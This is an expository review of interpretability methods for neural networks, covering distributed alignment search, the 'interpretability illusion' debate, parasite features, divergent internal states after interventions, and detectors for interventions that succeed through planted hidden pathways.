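Some of this gain is automatic, because adding a graph to the list can only make it easier to find one that fits each input. The method also assigns inputs according to which swaps succeed, and counts only swaps between inputs assigned to the same graph. The result would be more convincing if a rule stated in advance, such as "the model adds the first two numbers first when they are small", predicted the assignments. The paper uses such a rule to illustrate the idea but doesn't report finding one. The classifiers in the bucketing study go further, because they sort inputs that haven't yet been tested with swaps.

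Dividing up the inputs can also hide a failure. In the ReLU example with 1s and 200s, every failed swap is between the two groups. If we scored each group separately, we would report two perfect matches and miss the mistake in the graph's last step. Li and colleagues avoid this by treating failures between groups as evidence that the graph lacks a variable.

### When the training data teach a different mechanism

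The choice of inputs can also affect which explanation researchers find. In Olah's toy model, a transcoder learned to replace a layer that takes absolute values. Training it repeatedly on one input, three 1s followed by zeros, led it to memorise that input.

Most of the training inputs were lists of random numbers between −1 and 1, with some set to zero. The memorised feature multiplies the sum of the first three numbers by a constant, subtracts a threshold and passes the result through a ReLU. With a constant of 1 and a threshold of 2, for example, it would produce three 1s on the repeated input and output zeros unless the first three numbers added up to more than 2. Random inputs seldom reach that total, so the feature rarely interferes with them.

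Olah found that memorisation occurred only when the input recurred and training penalised the transcoder for using many features at once. The features for the first three numbers also shifted so that they stayed inactive on the repeated input.

An accuracy score wouldn't reveal the problem, because the more often the repeated input appears, the more the transcoder's correct output for it counts towards the average. However, Olah thinks there is a limit to how far a transcoder can differ from the model's mechanism, because it replaces one layer at a time and has to reproduce that layer's output. If two sorting programs had to hold the same list in memory after every step, they would probably have to be the same program. Olah asks readers to treat these results as preliminary, and they concern a learned replacement rather than a graph tested with swaps. But DAS also learns from a sample of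 inputs, and could similarly learn something specific to that sample.

### Typical behaviour or a missed mechanism

A graph that fits only some inputs may correctly describe what the network usually does, as the commenter who wanted to attach conditions to the two-input puzzle argued. Networks can also treat some inputs as special cases. Olah expects real models to memorise some of their training data, and an explanation of such a model should include the memorised cases. The toy transcoder's special feature was wrong only because the layer it replaced had no such feature.

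A partial fit may also mean that researchers have missed part of the mechanism. In the logic task, "the answer is C" is correct for seven-eighths of inputs: those where "A and B" is false or where A, B and C are all true. But the model has to compute "A and B" to determine whether the answer depends on C. A graph that omits this step is incomplete even on the inputs where it predicts the right answer.

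The difference seems to depend on whether the network computes the condition. The ReLU network has no part that checks whether its inputs are 0s and 1s before it compares the pairs. It does the same thing to every input, and the equality graph is a simplification that works over a certain range. In the logic task, the condition is a variable inside the model that researchers can find and change. If the condition affects what the later layers do, it belongs in the graph.

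Researchers who mainly want to predict what a model will do on unfamiliar inputs have reason to ask for more than a graph that fits on a limited range of inputs. The philosopher Nicholas Shea has argued that we should attribute a representation to a system only if that representation plays a pivotal role in how the system generalises. Geiger and colleagues find this sensible when the aim is to predict behaviour across a wide and perhaps vaguely defined task.

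For the prompts about containers, we don't yet know whether the model looks up people by position near the ends of the list and uses some other method in the middle, or combines position with other information throughout, with position strong enough to decide the answer only near the ends. Li and colleagues take the success of the autoencoder features as a sign that the model itself encodes the difference between the buckets, but the classifier is a kind of probe, so it shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers would have to change those features and see whether the model starts to handle a prompt about the middle of the list like one about the end.

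## Whether an intervention may combine directions the model keeps apart

A classifier can find information in a network's activations that the network never uses. Interventions should avoid this problem, because changing unused information should not change the answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how the problem can return. A single swap can pick up a difference along a direction that later layers ignore and write it into another direction that they respond to. The answer then changes as the graph predicts, although the network does not connect the two directions in ordinary runs. Researchers have since argued about whether this is a fault in the method or just a fact about networks.

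### An ignored neuron and a silent one

The simplest example in the paper is a network that takes a number x and outputs x. Its hidden state is h = (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, so h₃ carries x to the output. The value h₁ has no effect on the output, and Makelov and colleagues call a direction like this causally disconnected. They call a direction like h₂ dormant, because h₂ is zero for every input but would change the output if an intervention made it nonzero.

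Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying h₃ from the source gives (1, 0, 5) and the expected output of 5. If we instead leave h₃ alone and swap the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2, we use a direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally. That component is 1/√2 in the base run and 5/√2 in the source run. Replacing the base component with the source component adds (2, 2, 0) to the base state, which becomes (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

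The same thing happens for any two numbers. With a source input x′, the new state is ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x), and the output is x′. The two runs differ in h₁, and swapping along the mixed direction adds half of that difference to h₂, whose weight of 2 restores the full difference in the output. Swapping only h₁ or only h₂ would not change the output.

The mixed direction therefore has an IIA of 100%. A researcher who found it might report that the network carries x in h₁ and h₂, even though h₁ does not affect the output and h₂ is always zero. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

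### Name position in GPT-2 Small

To look for the same effect in a language model, they used indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to end a sentence with the recipient's name rather than the giver's, which appears twice. Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 Small does this. Some attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) in layers 7 and 8 write into the residual stream whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. The feed-forward block of layer 8 lies between the two groups and seemed to contribute little.

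This block has 3,072 hidden neurons but adds a vector of only 768 numbers to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden state therefore have no effect on anything that follows. Any direction in the hidden state splits into a part that the block's output weights discard and a part that they pass on.

Makelov and colleagues ran DAS twice to find two directions for name position, one inside the block and one in the residual stream just after layer 8. They tested both on new names, objects and places in a new sentence template. Their main measure was the gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong name. A fall of 100% closes the gap, and a larger fall means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

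| What they swapped | Fall in the gap | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The block's whole hidden state | −8% | 0.0% |
| The DAS direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that the output weights pass on | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the main name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

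In the block, removing the discarded part of the direction eliminated most of the effect, although that part can't influence the output by itself. Swapping the whole hidden state even slightly raised the model's confidence in the right name. In the residual stream, all three swaps had similar effects. The heads in layers 7 and 8 were the only ones whose output along that direction depended on the order of the names, as one would expect of the real signal.

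They then tried DAS on a copy of the block with random weights and added the effect of each swap to the real block's output. The direction DAS found there had an even larger effect. This suggests that such a direction exists because of where the block is in the network, regardless of what the block computes.

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in any feed-forward block that lies between two parts of a model that communicate through the residual stream. The block receives the information even if it doesn't use it, and most of that information survives in its hidden state, including in the dimensions that the output weights discard. Those weights can also write to any direction in the residual stream, including the one that the later part reads. DAS only has to combine a discarded direction that carries the information with a hidden direction that affects the later part. It would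 be surprising if every such block took part in the computation.

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern with facts in the published version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They took 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL knows, such as the locations of two landmarks. For each pair, they trained a direction in a feed-forward block to make the model give one fact's answer when asked about the other. This often worked in many layers, but the effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that the block discards.

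The paper also proves that each such swap has the same effect at that token as a small edit to the block's output weights. This could explain why Hase and colleagues found that researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it. An edit can create a new route to the answer without changing the one the model normally uses.

### The reply from the DAS researchers

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". On their reading, a direction counts as illusory if swapping it works but swapping only the part that later weights pass on has much less effect. They argue that good explanations can also count as illusory by this definition, and give h₃ in the small network as an example.

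The output there is 2h₂ + h₃, so only the hidden state's movement along (0, 2, 1) changes it. The direction of h₃ is (0, 0, 1), which splits into (0, 0.4, 0.2), the part that the weights pass on, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), the part that they discard. Wu and colleagues put the first part into the swap formula, with a base of 1 and a source of 5, and got an output of 1.8 instead of 5. By this standard, the direction of h₃ would count as an illusion, even though it is obviously the correct one.

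But this calculation is wrong, because the formula works only for a vector of length one, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. The original test swaps the whole component along the line that contains this vector, so we have to rescale the vector to length one first. The base state then becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 3.2 + 1.8 = 5, so the direction of h₃ passes the test. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the effect larger, but in this example rescaling removes it.

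Even with the correction, the test can't distinguish the good direction from the bad one on the network that was meant to explain the illusion. The network has a single output, so whenever the weights pass on part of a direction, that part lies along (0, 2, 1). The rescaled swap therefore also gives 5 for the mixed direction (1, 1, 0)/√2.

The reply's broader point doesn't depend on this calculation. Most of the h₃ direction lies in dimensions that don't affect the output. Nothing about training prevents a network's representations from extending into such dimensions, so overlap with them isn't a flaw by itself.

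Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the labels in the small network are arbitrary. We could describe its hidden state with a different set of three perpendicular axes, starting with (1, 1, 0)/√2. In this description, that first axis carries x to the output, another varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the third is always zero. The direction of h₃ is then a mix of the last two axes, and being that kind of mix is what made (1, 1, 0)/√2 look suspicious under the original axes.

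Wu and colleagues compare the network to the sum x − x + x, which copies x in two different ways. Written in terms of the sum and difference of h₁ and h₂, the output is (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) + h₃. In ordinary runs, each of the three terms has the size of x, and the first two cancel. Swapping along the mixed direction changes only one of the cancelling terms.

Under the same reading, GPT-2's layer 8 block would contain two strong signals about name position that almost cancel. Makelov and colleagues admit they can't rule this out, but they think it unlikely. The experiment with random weights supports them, because we wouldn't expect a block that has learned nothing to contain a signal and its opposite. Their case also assumes that attention heads and feed-forward blocks are the right units for an explanation. If we allowed axes that mix the activations of different components, as in the small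 network, it would be much harder to argue that the direction in the block is illusory.

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence, taking an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find anything because GPT-2 gets over 90% of the sentences right. They note that the score gap can fall by half when the probability of the right name drops only from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 starts with a gap of about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1. A fall of 46.7% would reduce the odds to about 6 to 1, a substantial change for one part of a network.

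Their own experiments also suggest that a low IIA is weak evidence here. When they ran DAS on each head of layer 8 separately, IIA was 0% every time, even for the two heads that earlier work had found important. The signal is spread over several heads, so changing one rarely changes the answer.

Their objection to the experiment with facts is stronger. DAS learned each direction from a single pair of facts and was tested on the same pair. The only graph this could support is "give whatever answer the source gives", which any model that gives an answer would match. Geiger, who worked on the reply, also joined Makelov and colleagues for the published version of their paper. There they say that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

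### Linking two directions that a model really uses

Makelov and colleagues advised researchers to look for variables in the residual stream. All later computation at a token passes through it, so they thought a direction there was much less likely to get its effect from a dormant pathway. But *Parasite Features*, from 2026, reports spurious matches in the residual stream itself. A swap can produce these matches by linking two directions that the model uses for separate purposes, even if neither direction is ignored or dormant.

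English speakers choose between "he" and "she" by gender and between "is" and "are" by number. A competent language model needs both distinctions, but a singular subject's gender should not affect the verb. Suppose a proposed graph has masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman next to the counter are". A map can make the model match this graph under intervention by linking a direction that separates the subjects by gender to one that controls the verb.

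Sutter and colleagues call the direction that separates the inputs a discriminative direction. A steering direction is one along which a large enough change reliably moves the output one way or the other. A parasite feature is an apparent variable that a map creates by linking a discriminative direction to a causally unrelated steering direction. The 2023 illusion is the special case in which later layers ignore the discriminative direction and ordinary inputs leave the steering direction inactive.

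### Why a linear map is enough

Let g be a model's activation along the gender direction and n its activation along the verb direction. Suppose g is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and n is −3 for both because both are singular. The model produces a singular verb when n is below −1 and a plural verb when n is above 1.

A linear map can re-describe the pair (g, n) as (g, n − 3g). The new coordinates are (−1, 0) for "man" and (1, −6) for "woman". We pair the proposed gender variable with the first coordinate and copy its value from "woman" into the run on "man", which gives (1, 0). Converting this back into activations gives g = 1 and n − 3 = 0, so n is now 3 and the model writes "are".

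The swap was meant to replace only g, but because it held n − 3g fixed, changing g also changed n. Likewise, under the translation in the circuit with D1 and D2, changing D1 while holding the invented variable Y2 fixed also changed D2.

In general, if a linear map swaps one coordinate, the state after the swap is

b + (r · (s − b)) w

Here b and s are the base and source activations. The swap measures the difference between them along the direction r and adds the change along the direction w. In the example, r is (1, 0) and w is (1, 3). The difference along r is 2, so the swap adds (2, 6) to the base state. With linear maps, the only requirement on r and w is that r · w = 1.

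The theorem in *Parasite Features* gives three conditions under which some invertible linear map produces the match:

1. There is a steering direction. The output is of one kind whenever the activation along it is above a threshold δ_steer, and of the other kind whenever it is below −δ_steer.
2. There is a discriminative direction. Inputs in one class have activations above δ_disc along it, and inputs in the other class have activations below −δ_disc.
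3. The two directions are not parallel, and the classes are far enough apart and tight enough that

gap / spread > (max + δ_steer) / (2 δ_disc)

In the last condition, gap is the smallest distance between any ordinary state and a steering threshold. Max is the largest absolute value of any ordinary activation along the steering direction. Spread is the largest difference within one class along the discriminative direction.

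When the two directions are perpendicular, the two sides limit how strongly the map should amplify the difference it reads. The right side is the lower limit, which is enough to push any state across the threshold when the source comes from the other class. The left side is the upper limit, above which a swap within a class might also cross a threshold. Suppose g varies by up to 0.1 within each gender and δ_disc is 0.9. The gap is then 2 and max is 3, so the limits are about 2.2 and 20, and our map's factor of 3 lies between them.

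The theorem guarantees a match only if the network already solves the task, which the three conditions do not require. The proof shows that swaps within a class leave the output unchanged, so the graph predicts their results correctly only if the network already gives the graph's answer. If a model writes "the woman is" where the graph predicts "are", it will still write "is" after a swap between two feminine subjects. In the gender experiment, the researchers avoided this problem by training swaps within a gender to leave the model's preference unchanged.

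Sutter and colleagues also prove a version for rotations, with stricter conditions. A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, so it can't amplify the difference. In the example, a rotation that used the direction midway between gender and verb number would add (1, 1). This would raise n only from −3 to −2, so the verb would stay singular. The rotation is guaranteed to work only if δ_disc is larger than max + δ_steer, which requires the classes to be very far apart compared with the distance the state must move, and the variation within each class to be small.

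### Making gender control the verb

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Their rotation+linear map rotates the whole activation vector and then applies an invertible linear map to only the first two coordinates. A swap replaces the first of these two coordinates. The two coordinates form a plane, so we can draw what each intervention does.

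They trained the maps on 400 sentence pairs and tested them on 50 new pairs. The maps were applied at the subject's last token in Pythia-1b, which handles both gender and number well. With rotation+linear maps, changing the subject's gender strongly shifted the model's choice between singular and plural verbs in many layers, most of all in layer 4. Rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect.

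To see how the map worked, they moved randomly chosen test sentences to points all over the plane and recorded how the preference for plural verbs changed. Masculine and feminine sentences formed two clusters along one diagonal, both in a region where the preference hardly changed. The regions that favoured singular and plural verbs lay on opposite sides of the clusters, along the other diagonal. Moving a sentence from one gender cluster to the other would therefore hardly affect the verb, and the swap changed it by pushing the sentence off the diagonal that joins the clusters.

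The result was different for a graph that describes ordinary English, in which the subject's number determines the verb's number. Each cluster lay inside the region for its own verb form, and the same direction separated the sentences and changed the verb.

### The carry-one variable

The other main experiment used a graph that researchers had seriously proposed, whereas nobody studying a language model is likely to propose that gender controls verb number. For two-digit addition, the *MIB* benchmark suggests that a model may add the ones digits, add the tens digits, and keep a variable for whether to carry a one. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of these sums right, but researchers using rotations had failed to find the carry variable in it.

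In one example, the base is 27 + 64 = 91, where the ones digits add to 11 and we carry a 1. The source is 18 + 11 = 29, where nothing is carried. Copying the carry variable from the source should change the base's answer to 81. Sutter and colleagues trained rotation+linear maps on 34,400 pairs of sums at the last token of the input and tested them on 1,000 new items. The maps succeeded in several layers and worked best in layer 20.

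The plane for layer 20 resembled the one for gender, which gives reason to doubt that Llama has a carry variable that rotations are too rigid to find. Sums with and without a carry formed two clusters in a region where the answer stayed the same, and the regions where the answer rose or fell by 10 lay on either side of it. If the later layers used this separation to decide the tens digit, moving a sum from one cluster to the other should have changed the answer by 10.

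The researchers then kept the same distinction between sums with and without a carry but required the map to change the answer by a different amount. It succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every amount from 1 to 9. Carrying a one never changes a sum by 3, for example, so these matches are spurious. This is the most convincing evidence in the paper because it shows that the method would have produced a carry variable in layer 20 whether or not the model used one there.

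They also removed the plane from the model's activations in layer 20. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes gave an average of 99.12%, with a variation of 0.13 points over ten trials. The drop is larger than that variation, so the plane may contribute slightly, but the model doesn't depend on it. This would be weaker evidence on its own, since models can sometimes compensate for parts that researchers remove.

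The result also fits what Feucht and colleagues found in the same model. Llama appears to combine the numbers in the feed-forward block of layer 18, so by layer 20 the sum should already include any carry. Information about whether there was a carry could remain in the activations without affecting the answer further. Llama might still compute a carry in an earlier layer, or represent it nonlinearly, as Sutter and colleagues point out.

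### What shows that two directions are unrelated

The definition of a parasite feature requires the two directions to be causally unrelated, a term Sutter and colleagues leave partly informal. They offer two conditions, either of which they think should generally be enough. One is that the directions represent concepts that are unrelated in the training data, so a competent model should process them separately. The other is that the directions don't interact inside the model, so moving along the discriminative direction doesn't change how far the state has to move along the steering direction to change the output.

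The condition about concepts works well for gender and verb number, but it relies on an assumption about what the model learned. In another experiment, the researchers gave Llama sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and asked for the sentiment. A rotation+linear map made the answer depend on whether the noun was about entertainment or food. On new words, swapping the two topics made the intended answer about 37 times as likely relative to the other one. This looks like another parasite, but a model could have learned that restaurant reviews tend to be harsher than concert reviews, and might really use the topic as weak evidence.

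The condition about concepts doesn't help with carrying, because whether we carry obviously matters for the tens digit. The answer depends instead on how the model behaves. The picture of the plane is useful here mainly because it shows that sums can move between the two clusters without changing the model's answer. The right angle between the two diagonals matters less, because the linear part of the map can stretch the plane, so directions that are perpendicular in the picture may not be perpendicular in the network. However, the picture covers only two dimensions of one layer at one token, and the model could use carry information that lies elsewhere.

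Someone who thinks that matching a graph means implementing it could object that "unrelated" depends on the coordinates we choose. If we describe the model by g and n − 3g, both coordinates affect the verb. Gender raises the first and lowers the second, and the effects cancel because 3g + (n − 3g) = n. Under this description, the model has a variable through which gender affects the verb and another that cancels that effect. This is the same structure as x − x + x, and the definition of a match does not exclude it.

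Sutter and colleagues reply that any pair of directions that satisfies their conditions would pass the test, so accepting one such variable means accepting them all. In layer 20 of Llama, we would have to say that carrying changes the sum by 1, by 2, and so on up to 10, and that other variables cancel the wrong changes. A match that is available for every one of these amounts can't be a reason to believe in any particular one, though the definition of implementation can still be kept.

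### Rotations, richer maps and how common the problem is

Restricting researchers to rotations would prevent some of these mistakes. Rotations failed to find the carry variable, and in Pythia-1b and Qwen2-1.5b they were less reliable than richer maps at making gender control the verb form. In Qwen2, the best rotation made the intended verb form about 8 times as likely relative to the other one, and the best rotation+linear map made it about 17 times as likely. But in GPT-2 Medium both kinds of map made it about 12 times as likely, and rotations did slightly better. The direction that DAS found in GPT-2 Small's feed-forward block came from a rotation, so the restriction would not have excluded it.

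The restriction also has a drawback, because two genuine variables may not lie along perpendicular directions. The linear maps scored much better than rotations on Grant and colleagues' counting task, but we can't tell from the score whether they found variables that the rotations missed or linked directions that the network keeps apart.

Sutter and colleagues think parasite features are probably very common, since inputs naturally form clusters and models contain many directions that change the output. They easily found them in every task they describe, across four models. But most possible parasites are harmless, because they correspond to graphs that no one would propose. Only one of their examples, the carry-one variable, comes from a graph that researchers had proposed for other reasons, and they didn't recheck the matches reported in other papers. So we know that spurious variables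 like these are easy to create, but not how many have been published.

Checking for unusual internal states may not catch an intervention that combines directions the model keeps apart. The 2023 illusion depended on activating a direction that ordinary inputs leave inactive. A verb-number direction, however, is active whenever a sentence has a plural subject. A swap from "woman" to "man" that also changed this direction could therefore leave the model in a state it often reaches without intervention, though never from a sentence about one man.

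## Whether it matters that interventions create unnatural internal states

Some swaps leave a model in a state it often reaches by itself, but others create states that no input produces. A causal graph is supposed to describe ordinary runs, so it isn't obvious what we can learn about those runs from the model's behaviour in a state that no input produces.

### How two natural states make an unnatural one

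Suppose the natural states for one kind of input fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, (r, 0) and (0, r) are both states on the edge. Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, about 41% further out than the edge.

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to prove that swapping coordinates between enough pairs of states will eventually produce a state outside the disc. If the states fill the disc evenly and we pair them at random, about 9.5% of swaps do so.

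They also prove that, in general, swaps are guaranteed to give natural states only if every natural value of one coordinate can occur with every natural value of the others. If the natural states form a convex region (one with no holes or dents), that region must be a box with its sides parallel to the axes. Rotating the coordinates can align a tilted box with the axes, but no rotation can turn a disc into a box.

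The small ReLU network for hierarchical equality meets this condition when its inputs are 0s and 1s. Its first two hidden neurons hold (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), and so do the other two. The possible inputs produce all nine combinations, so swapping a whole pair of neurons always gives a natural state. Swapping one neuron between (1, 0) and (0, 1) can give (1, 1), which no input produces.

In a strict sense, almost any edited state is unnatural. We could list all possible prompts one by one, so the states they produce are separate points in a continuous space. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that adding a typical steering vector to a model's activations almost surely gives a state that no prompt produces exactly. But this is true even of edits too small to matter, so researchers usually ask how far an edited state lies from the region that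 natural states fill.

### Measurements in language models

Grant and colleagues measured how much edited states differ from natural ones under three common intervention methods. They used the Earth Mover's Distance (EMD), the least average movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another.

- Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two conditions to a state. They tested it on 100 contexts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
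- A sparse autoencoder replaces a state with its own reconstruction of it. They tested 2,000 reconstructions from layer 25 of the same model.
- DAS swaps a learned subspace. They tested 1,000 swaps in a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters.

For all three methods, the edited states were further from the natural states than a comparison set of natural states was. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the methods or their conclusions wrong.

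*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found the same for sparse autoencoders with another measure, the Fréchet distance. It compares the averages and spreads of two sets of states. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, two sets of natural states were 0.22 apart, while reconstructed and natural states were 1.99 apart. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 2.60 and 6.91.

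Unnatural states can also produce unnatural outputs. The states that Llama-3.1-8B uses for days of the week form a loop, and a straight line between two days cuts across the inside. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved the model's state along such lines. Its answers jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and in some tasks, near the middle of the line, unrelated words became more likely than any sensible answer. When they moved the state around the loop instead, the answers passed through the days in order.

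### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call an edited state divergent if it falls outside the states that naturally occur for the kind of input the intervention is meant to imitate. They consider divergence harmless to many claims if it lies in directions that later computation ignores. An example is a change only in dimensions that the output weights of GPT-2 Small's layer 8 block discard.

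Divergence can also be harmless when it occurs along a direction the network uses. Suppose two variables, a and b, rise together, and later layers use only the sign of b. On one input a is 1 and b is 2, and on another a is 5 and b is 6. Copying b from the first input into the second gives a = 5 and b = 2, a combination no input produces. But b is still positive, so the output stays the same.

Pernicious divergence recruits a hidden pathway or changes behaviour in a way that the experiment doesn't reveal. Grant and colleagues build a small example in which three ReLU units read a state of four numbers. If the units add up to more than zero, the network answers A, and otherwise it answers B. Each class has two natural states. The intervention adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class B states:

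| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Edited B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| Edited B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |

One edited state produces A through unit 1, as one of the natural A states does. The other produces A through unit 3, which is zero in every natural state. The intervention still seems to work perfectly, because both edited states produce A.

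Grant and colleagues then move the edited state to the nearest mixture of the natural A states. The network no longer answers A, which they take to confirm that divergence caused the original effect. However, this correction sends both edited states to the same point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are at zero. It removes the effect that used unit 1 as well as the one that used unit 3. An effect can therefore disappear after such a correction even if it did not come from a hidden pathway.

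An edit can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, and a context signal that favours it. After the edit that activates unit 3, the network still answers A if the signal is absent, but it switches to C when the signal exceeds 0.75. Without the edit, it switches only when the signal exceeds 1.25. A researcher who tested only contexts without the signal would miss this effect.

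For this reason, Grant and colleagues ask researchers to report how much divergence their interventions cause and to test the interventions in several contexts. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, a 2026 paper on merging models, does both. It applies the same intervention at five depths and on three sets of prompts.

### Why the harm depends on the claim

Grant and colleagues conclude that nobody can list all the harmless divergences without first deciding which claims matter. The edit that works through unit 3 supports the claim that changing a direction can control the output, but it is misleading as evidence that the network ordinarily tells A from B this way. Likewise, a change that later layers cancel out is harmless to a claim about the whole network's output, but not to a claim about a layer where the change still has an effect.

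Some claims can only be tested with unnatural states. In the two-input puzzle, X1 and X2 are always equal, and the mistaken graph fails only when researchers make them differ, which a rule against unnatural states would forbid.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, similarly argue that experiments that change one part of a model at a time can miss an interaction between two parts, because they reach only some combinations of the parts' outputs. They recorded 185 runs in three language models, each run with a pair of attention outputs. In 171 runs, the interaction's measured effect was more than ten times as large, in mean square, when they changed both outputs together as when they changed one at a time.

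We should therefore be suspicious of an unnatural state when an intervention's success depends on behavior the network shows only in such states, but not merely because the state is unnatural.

### The counterfactual latent loss

One precaution is to train interventions to stay close to natural states. Grant and colleagues did this by adapting the counterfactual latent loss to DAS. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) had introduced the loss to compare two networks when researchers can't intervene on one of them, as is often the case with a brain.

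Suppose that a swap should leave Y1 True and Y2 False. We collect natural states from runs in which Y1 is True and Y2 is False, and average them to get a target, t. If the swap produces the state h, the loss is

½‖h − t‖² − ½ cos(h, t)

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. DAS minimises a weighted sum of this loss and its usual loss, which rewards the right output.

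In the Llama-based model, a small weight on the new loss reduced the EMD without reducing IIA. Grant and colleagues also tested a version that applies the loss separately to each variable's subspace and doesn't use the output. They trained a small network to sort artificial states with two meaningful features and 16 dimensions of noise into ten classes. Along the two features, the EMD fell from 0.032 with ordinary DAS to 0.007 with the new loss, while IIA was above 99% with both.

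When maps were trained on one group of classes and tested on another, those trained with the new loss did better. Across 30 trained maps, those with a higher EMD tended to have a lower IIA on the unfamiliar classes.

These results are useful, but the loss reduces harmless and pernicious divergence alike. It also requires natural states with the right combination of values, and the data for the Llama experiment contained so few that the researchers had to generate more. An average of natural states can also be unnatural. In the example with three units, the average of the two natural A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network classifies as B.

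Luo and colleagues instead correct states after the edit. They trained a diffusion model on a billion activations and used it to move edited states back towards natural ones, which made the language model's text more fluent at the same steering strength. But neither more fluent text nor a smaller distance from natural states shows that an intervention works through the language model's usual mechanism.

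*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect that the distance between a component's original and replacement activations matters. It studies how much the component's measured effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing, and proves an upper limit on this interaction that shrinks as the two activations get closer. If the later computation is affine (a linear function plus a constant), the interaction is zero at any distance. A small distance can therefore limit the interaction, but how much a large one matters depends on the later layers.

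### Planting hidden pathways

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions used a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by planting such pathways in four language models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). The models had two tasks, choosing "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet" and choosing "he" or "she" after one such as "The king from Paris said that".

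A planted unit adds up the activations in one direction and turns on only when the sum exceeds a threshold. Liu and Chen set the threshold slightly above the largest sum on any test prompt. The unit therefore stayed at zero on these prompts and didn't change the model's answers, but an intervention could push the sum past the threshold.

They planted 24 units at a time. Half responded to directions in which the model's natural states vary a lot, so an intervention could reach them by going too far in a familiar direction. The other half responded to directions in which natural states barely vary. The units affected the answer in one of four ways:

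- Silent pathways wrote directly towards an answer.
- Hijack pathways drove one existing neuron.
- Distributed pathways drove 64 existing neurons.
- In-range pathways drove 128 existing neurons but kept each one within its natural range, so that only the combination was unusual.

Liu and Chen ran each intervention with the planted pathways on and then off. They labeled it a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the intended answer with the pathways on but the answer flipped with them off. They also recorded whether the pathways supplied more than half of the margin between the two answers. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, which varied the model, task, layer and pathway type, among other things.

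### Looking at later layers instead of distance

Liu and Chen's detector records the range of values that each neuron in the later feed-forward layers takes on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer, without using these labels. It then repeats the intervention while clamping each of those neurons to its range, so a value above the maximum becomes the maximum. Finally, it measures how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears.

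For example, suppose the model's scores for "he" and "she" typically differ by 4. After an intervention, "she" scores 5 higher than "he", but with clamping it scores only 1 higher. The detector's score is (5 − 1) / 4 = 1, which means that activity outside the natural range added 4 to the difference, as much as the typical difference. If the divergence lies only in directions that don't affect later layers, clamping doesn't change the difference and the detector's score is zero.

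They judged each detector by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success than to a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tends to score genuine successes higher.

The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models and two tasks. Liu and Chen group the silent, hijack and distributed pathways together because all three push single units outside their natural range.

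| Detector | Pathways visible in single units | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' test | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Clamping later units | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
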